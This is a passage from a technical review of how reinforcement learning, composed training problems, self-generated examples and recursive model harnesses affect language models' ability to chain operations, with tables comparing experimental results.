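The studies differ in at least four ways that could affect the outcome: whether the starting model sometimes produces a correct composite answer, whether the reward requires composition, whether the task is to execute operations that the problem supplies or to find unknown ones, and whether the model writes out its steps. The table compares the experiments on these points.

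| Experiment | Correct composites before RL | Reward requires composition | Execute or find | Written steps | Effect of RL on composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, single functions | Sometimes | No | Execute | Yes | Little |
| Yuan and colleagues, pairs | Sometimes | Yes | Execute | Yes | Large gain |
| Kong and colleagues, three functions | Sometimes | Yes | Execute | Yes | Large gain |
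| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, after two-part problems | Not reported | Yes | Execute | Yes | Large gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, after separate problems | Not reported | Yes | Execute | Yes | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, 11–14 operations | Sometimes | Yes | Execute | Yes | Large gain |
| Zhang and colleagues, 17–20 operations | Almost never | Yes | Execute | Yes | Little or none |
| *OMEGA* | Varies | No | Often a new method | Yes | Mostly little |
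| Park and colleagues, Countdown | Rarely | Yes | Find | Yes | Large gain |
| Fu and Liu, SCAN length split | Sometimes | Yes | Execute | No | More reliable, few new solutions |
| Ma and Anand, after single steps | Never in 256,000 attempts | Yes | Find | No | None |
| Ma and Anand, after two steps | Sometimes | Yes | Find | No | Slightly more reliable |

The evidence is strongest for the condition on the reward. Yuan et al. and Kong et al. each used one starting model to compare RL on single functions with RL on compositions. Only RL on compositions brought large gains. *Composition-RL* also reports gains from composed problems in ordinary mathematics. But a suitable reward isn't enough, since RL failed in several experiments that had one.

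Several experiments have tested whether a model must produce some correct answers before RL can teach it new compositions, but none tested this condition in isolation. It follows from how GRPO works that it can't learn from the reward when the model never succeeds. How often the model must succeed is less clear, because the experiments usually raised the success rate with supervised training on compositions, which may also have taught the model other things that helped RL. In the grid tasks, occasional success was not enough. The model's success rate averaged about 2% on two-step tasks, but its successes came from only about a fifth of them, so most tasks may still have provided no signal.

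RL may fail when a model must find unknown operations rather than execute given ones, but this is a conjecture and the evidence is mixed. RL worked on both Countdown and Abdulsalam and colleagues' letter puzzle, although the model must search for the right expression in the first and the right moves in the second. Searching may matter mainly because it makes early successes rarer. Ma and Anand suggest instead that they got a negative result because their model had no relevant experience from pretraining, whereas models in other studies may have had some. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving a model the grid programs and asking it only to execute them.

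**Written steps.** Researchers have only partly tested this condition. Ma and Anand trained some models to write a short explanation before the program. With 250 two-step programs, these models had a pass@64 of 23.0% or 25.6% before RL, depending on the style of explanation. GRPO raised this by at most 3 to 4 points, leaving them below the 32.8% that a model without explanations reached before RL.

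However, the explanations often did not match the programs. In one case, the explanation mentioned one operation and the program used another. A script had also generated the training explanations from fixed patterns, so they never showed a model trying an idea, noticing a mistake and going back. Ma and Anand did not test that kind of reasoning, which could let a model check a two-step program against the example grids before answering. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model wrote out its steps and still failed when its supervised data contained no composite problems, so written steps aren't sufficient on their own.

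## Which training data and outside structure carry models to deeper compositions?

If reinforcement learning teaches composition only when the reward requires it, practising single operations should do little to help a model perform sequences of them, even if each operation becomes reliable. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, by Yu He and colleagues, tests this with data structures, the ways programs arrange stored information.

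In a single-operation problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the array [1, 2, 3], counting from 0. The answer is [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a sequence problem, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Each operation needs the array that the previous one produced, so ten operations have a depth of 10.

The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO, either on single operations or on whole sequences. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30. For a sequence, the length is both the starting size of the data structure and the number of operations. The models wrote out their reasoning but were rewarded only for the final answer.

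| How the steps depend on each other | Task | Sequences after RL on single operations | Sequences after RL on sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill repeated | Insertions only | Slightly better than before | Clearly better |
| Several skills in a chain | Insertions and deletions mixed | Little or no gain | Clearly better |
| Branches that merge | Building a segment tree | Near zero on all but short problems | Much better, but falling sharply with length |

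In the first two settings, RL on sequences also improved performance on single operations. With mixed skills, it improved this performance about as much as training directly on single operations did. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same asymmetry on mixed insertions and deletions.

A segment tree repeatedly halves an array and stores a summary of each piece, including the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers. In the array 4, −1, 5, −2, the best run in the left half sums to 4 and the best in the right half to 5. The best run overall is 4 − 1 + 5 = 8, which crosses the middle. To find it, the model has to combine results for the two halves that it worked out at different points in its text.

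The two kinds of training had the same number of updates, but each sequence contained several operations, so the models trained on sequences were trained on more operations. In the segment-tree task, the models could also solve almost all the single operations before training, which left GRPO few failures to learn from. The asymmetry may therefore come partly from single operations being too easy.

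### Unfamiliar intermediate states

Yu He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound. If a model's error rate on single operations is ε, its probability of failing a sequence is at most

C × ε

C measures how well the single-operation problems cover the situations that arise within sequences. For each pair of an operation and its input, we divide the expected number of times the pair occurs in a correct sequence by its share of the single-operation problems. C is the largest of these ratios. For a sequence of T operations, C is normally at least T, and it equals T only if the sequences and the single-operation problems contain the same pairs in the same proportions.

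With perfect coverage, a model with a 1% error rate on single operations therefore fails on at most 20% of 20-operation sequences. When coverage is poor, the single-operation error rate may not limit the failure rate on sequences at all. Suppose very lopsided search trees make up 1% of single-operation problems but occur at 10% of the steps in a sequence, independently at each step. A model that fails on all of these trees and no others still gets 99% of single operations right, but it fails on about 88% of 20-step sequences, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

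In the other direction, from sequences to single operations, errors don't accumulate. The first step of a sequence is a single operation. If a mistake in that step always makes the final answer wrong, a model that gets 95% of sequences right must get at least 95% of first steps right. This guarantee covers only operations and inputs that can occur at the start of a sequence.

Merging branches creates another gap, because a model with two unfinished branches has to choose which to continue, and single-operation problems never include that choice. The bound describes the worst case, so it shows why success on single operations doesn't guarantee success on sequences, but it doesn't show that transfer must fail.

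Supervised training on worked solutions did not generalise as well as RL. The supervised model did well at the training lengths but much worse on longer problems. A program generated all of its training solutions from the same hand-written templates, so the comparison doesn't cover more varied supervised data.

RL on sequences also had limits. Training on search trees only slightly improved performance on a related structure that needs an additional operation, while training directly on that structure helped much more.

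A pilot study with calls to software tools found the same asymmetry. RL on requests that need one call did not generalise well to requests that need several, while RL on multi-call requests improved performance on both kinds. But a typical multi-call request asks for the weather in several cities, and no call depends on another's result. The pilot therefore supports training on whole requests but isn't evidence about nested composition.

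### Joining two existing problems

A program can easily generate long sequences of array operations, but varied mathematics problems are harder to produce. *Composition-RL*, by Xin Xu and colleagues, makes deeper problems by joining existing ones. Suppose the first problem asks for the sum of all n with |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7, and the second asks for a simpler form of

2((5p + 1) − 2p·4) + (4 − 1÷3)(6p − 9)

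A language model rewrites the first problem so that it defines X as that sum. It then replaces the first 1 in the second problem with Y and adds the sentence "Y is 6 less than X." A solver must now find X = 7 and then Y = 1 before it can simplify the expression to 16p − 31. The joined problem has the same answer as the second problem, so it is no harder to check.

Joining problems together also makes use of those that have become too easy to teach the model anything. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 mathematics problems, the share it solved on every attempt rose above 50% within 50 training steps and later settled at around 75%.

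Researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3 base models of four sizes on either the original problems or joined pairs of them, then tested the models on chains of three problems.

| Model | RL on original problems | RL on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These gains are large, but some of them may come from familiarity with the format, because only the training data with pairs included sentences like "Y is 6 less than X."

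Performance on ordinary problems is a better test of whether the models learned something general. With training sets of equal size, training on joined pairs raised the average score on six mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.4 points for the three smaller models and by 11.5 points for the largest.

Further experiments with the 4B model tested whether the link between the two problems mattered.

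| Training problems for the 4B model | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original problems | 28.1% |
| Two problems side by side, unconnected | 24.8% |
| Joined pairs, with the first answer supplied | 28.0% |
| Joined pairs | 30.3% |
| Joined chains of three | 29.8% |

The gain disappeared when the model did not have to work out the first answer itself. Training on chains of three was no better than training on pairs, but training on the original problems, then pairs, then chains of three brought the average to 36.4%. Each stage added more training, however, which may account for part of that improvement.

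### Examples that a model builds for itself

Joining problems in this way requires known answers. *Compositional Self-Improvement*, by Changho Shin and colleagues, studies what happens when a model supplies the answers itself. The method repeats the following steps:

1. A supplied rule splits a hard problem into parts.
2. The model answers each part.
3. Another rule joins the answers.
4. The model trains to give the joined answer to the whole problem directly.

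After each round, the problems get longer. In the comparison method, the model attempts the whole problem and trains on its own answer.

Small transformers that could find routes through one room learned to cross 2 to 13 connected rooms with an average accuracy of 80.9%. Other small transformers that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits reached 93.7% accuracy on sums of 8 to 23 digits. With the comparison method, accuracy in both tasks stayed at zero on problems larger than those the models had first learned.

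Shin and colleagues identify three ways the method can fail. One is that the model may answer the parts incorrectly. A route finder that started with 79.9% accuracy on single rooms ended at 19.4% on larger maps, while one that started at 99.4% reached 80.9%.

The rule for joining partial answers may also be wrong, even if each partial answer is correct. To add 1160 and 2245 in blocks of two digits, the model works out 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Writing these side by side gives 33105 instead of 3405. Keeping such examples in the training data reduced accuracy on longer sums to 33.5%. Filtering out every sum with a carry between blocks prevented this drop, and the model still learned to solve such sums, perhaps because it had practised carrying within blocks.

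Finally, a training set of correct examples may still leave out some kinds of cases. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The rule splits the string in two and takes the longer of the longest runs in each half, so it gives the wrong answer when a longer run crosses the middle. Filtering out those strings left the model with no examples of very long runs. Its overall accuracy was 97.6%, but its accuracy was almost zero on strings where the run across the middle was three symbols longer than the longest run in either half.

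The method also worked with pretrained models. Qwen3.5-2B first learned 119 text-processing commands and then trained on its own pipelines of two to four commands, where each command works on the previous one's output. It got 83% to 94% of new pipelines right, depending on length, including pipelines of five and six commands. The comparison method never exceeded 11%.

Thirty of the commands never appeared in training pipelines, although the model continued to train on them individually. Average accuracy was 88% on pipelines with none of these commands, 73% on those with one, and 46% on those made up entirely of them. SCAN's new-verb split poses the same difficulty, but here the model partly overcame it.

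A model can write a pipeline without working out the intermediate results, because the computer does that when it runs the commands. Questions that chain facts are a stricter test, since the model needs each answer to find the next. On questions with two to four steps, training on self-made examples beat the comparison method by 11 to 17 points for models with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. In the first round, 45% of the smallest model's joined answers were correct, compared with 65% of the largest model's.

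Such imperfect examples can still prepare a model for RL. On chains of five string functions, RL alone found no correct answer. After brief supervised training on examples the model had generated itself, 77% of which were correct, RL raised accuracy from 11.5% to 19.2%.

### Splitting the problem when it is asked

The rules that build these training examples could also split the test problems, which would make the extra training unnecessary. Shin and colleagues compared the two approaches.

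| Task | Before training, whole problem | Before training, problem split by a rule | After training, whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes through 2–13 rooms | 0% | 88.6% | 80.9% |
| Sums with 8–23 digits | 0% | 23.2% | 93.7% |
| Pipelines of 2–6 commands | 5.2% | 94.9% | 88.1% |
| Two-step questions, 9B model | 43.1% | 63.4% | 59.2% |
| Four-step questions, 9B model | 38.3% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
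| Five string functions (training includes RL) | 0% | 77.3% | 19.2% |

Splitting a problem works very well when the splitting rule is correct and the model solves each part reliably. The string model could already apply the functions one at a time, and most of its failures came from managing the whole chain. On sums, the rule produces the same carrying error every time, while the trained model has learned to avoid it. Splitting also requires one model call per part and a correct plan for every test problem, as least-to-most prompting did on SCAN.

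A recursive model chooses its own sub-problems. As *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines it, the model pauses its work by writing a sub-problem between special markers. A fresh copy of the model receives only that sub-problem and solves it, and only the answer goes back into the original text. For (2×2)² + 1, the model could pass (2×2)² to a second copy, which could pass 2×2 to a third. The first copy would then receive 16 and add 1.

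*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, by Chenxiao Yang and colleagues, tests how much it helps to hide everything except the current sub-problem from a model. Two six-layer transformers learned to evaluate nested expressions from the same worked solutions, which kept only the last digit of each result. One model could see the whole solution so far, while the other could see only the current sub-problem. The table compares their accuracy by the length of the complete solution, given as a multiple of the longest solution in training.

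| Length of solution | Sees everything | Sees only the sub-problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2–2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Yang and colleagues prove that a network that sees everything needs only a fixed number of extra layers to ignore the irrelevant text. The two networks also did about equally well on solutions of familiar length, so the difference on longer ones comes from what the first network learned, not from what it could represent. But the first network also had to process texts longer than any in its training, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether it relied on misleading clues or failed because the lengths were unfamiliar. Even the second network got worse when individual sub-problems were longer than those in training.

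### Programs that call the model

Other systems apply the same idea to existing language models. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the model's input. The model writes code to inspect the prompt, split it and call a model on the pieces. The code can keep the answers in variables and combine them without the main model reading them.

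For GPT-5, calling other models helped most on a task that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own and 43.9 when it could write code but not call other models. It scored 58.0 with one level of calls and 76.0 with three. The average cost per question rose from $0.16 to between $0.33 and $0.39. On another task, some runs cost far more than the rest, and the average cost with two levels of calls was $1.10 instead of $0.14.

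More levels did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors in its code, and with more levels these errors also affected the calls below. On one task, its score fell from 48 with one level to 26 with two.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also tested GPT-5.2 on a benchmark of long problems whose parts depend on each other.

| Percentage solved | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
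|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| With code and model calls | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| With written hints on splitting the problem as well | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the system did much worse than the model alone in mathematics and computer science. Calling a model on the parts of a problem doesn't help if the problem is split badly, and in these subjects people had to supply a good plan.

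### Training a model to use the surrounding program

A model can also learn to make better plans. A harness is the software that controls what text each call to a model contains and carries out the actions the model requests. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) argues that a good harness can turn an unfamiliar task into a series of familiar calls.

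One study used RL to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without a harness, the model learned the short tasks well but improved less on the long ones. With a recursive harness, which splits a task into separate model calls, its scores on the long tasks closely followed those on the short ones. Each call can stay the same size as the task grows. For example, if each call labels a small batch of questions, a longer list only requires more calls.

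On tasks that ordinary code can solve, such as following connections in a graph, the model also generalised well without calling other models. It only had to write a short program that works for any length. This is useful in practice, but the program does the repeated steps, so the result isn't evidence that the network can do those steps itself.

The learned plans did not transfer well to unrelated tasks. On eight harder benchmarks, the average score with the recursive harness rose from 15.3 to 22.3, about the same as the original model's 22.6 without any harness. The newer Qwen3.8-27B's score rose only from 46.1 to 48.5.

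Supervised training worked better, raising Qwen3.8-27B's score to 58.5. The resulting model, RLM-27B, also used fewer tokens, roughly 385,000 per task instead of 721,000. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had proposed plans for the training data after studying separate examples from each benchmark. The training therefore taught RLM-27B to carry out suitable plans, but the results don't show that it could have discovered them.

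The last experiment gave models sequences of four tasks, chosen from 87 that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time. If it solved each task independently at that rate, RLM-27B would complete about 90% of the sequences. It completed 55.2% when it worked through all four tasks in one growing text. Suggesting in the prompt that the model hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy lowered the completion rate to 47.2%, while training it to do so raised the rate to 77.5%. For the original Qwen3.8-27B, which was less reliable on the single tasks, the same training reduced the rate from 19.3% to 9.9%.

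In this experiment, a correct answer unlocks the next task but isn't an input to it. The experiment therefore tests whether a model stays reliable over a long series of tasks, rather than whether it can use one result to compute another.

How much composing the network does differs between these systems.

| System | Source of the plan | What passes results between steps |
|---|---|---|
| Problems split by a rule | People | A program |
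| Recursive model for expressions | The network, trained on worked examples | A program |
| GPT-5 writing Python | The network, sometimes with hints from people | Python code written by the network |
| RLM-27B | The network, trained on plans from a stronger model | Python code written by the network |
| Models after compositional self-improvement | The network | The network |

A high score from any of the first four systems reflects what the model and program can do together, so measuring the network's own ability also requires testing it without the program.

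### Choosing training problems

These results favour training on problems that combine skills over drilling each skill separately. The right depth depends on what the model can already do. Training on pairs was enough to improve performance on three-part mathematics problems, but RL on compositions of five string functions failed completely without preparation. The evidence better supports starting with pairs and adding depth once the model sometimes succeeds than starting with the deepest problems available.

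Every skill should also appear in some combinations, since models used commands less reliably in pipelines if they had practised each command only on its own. In *Composition-RL*, the variety of the second problem mattered most, possibly because the reward checks only the answer to that problem. Drawing the second problem from the full set gave an average of 31.4%, compared with 29.2% when only the first problem came from the full set. The hardest kinds of problem may be worth keeping even if the model rarely solves them, as small models failed to learn Countdown at all when training left out right-heavy patterns.

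Depth and variety help little if a shorter route leads to the same answer, as with the grid programs that a single operation could replace. For joined problems, researchers can check for such shortcuts by looking for the intermediate result in the model's reasoning. Only 0.43% of the answers that Xu and colleagues analysed had a correct final answer but a wrong value for the first problem, so the model rarely got the reward without solving both parts.
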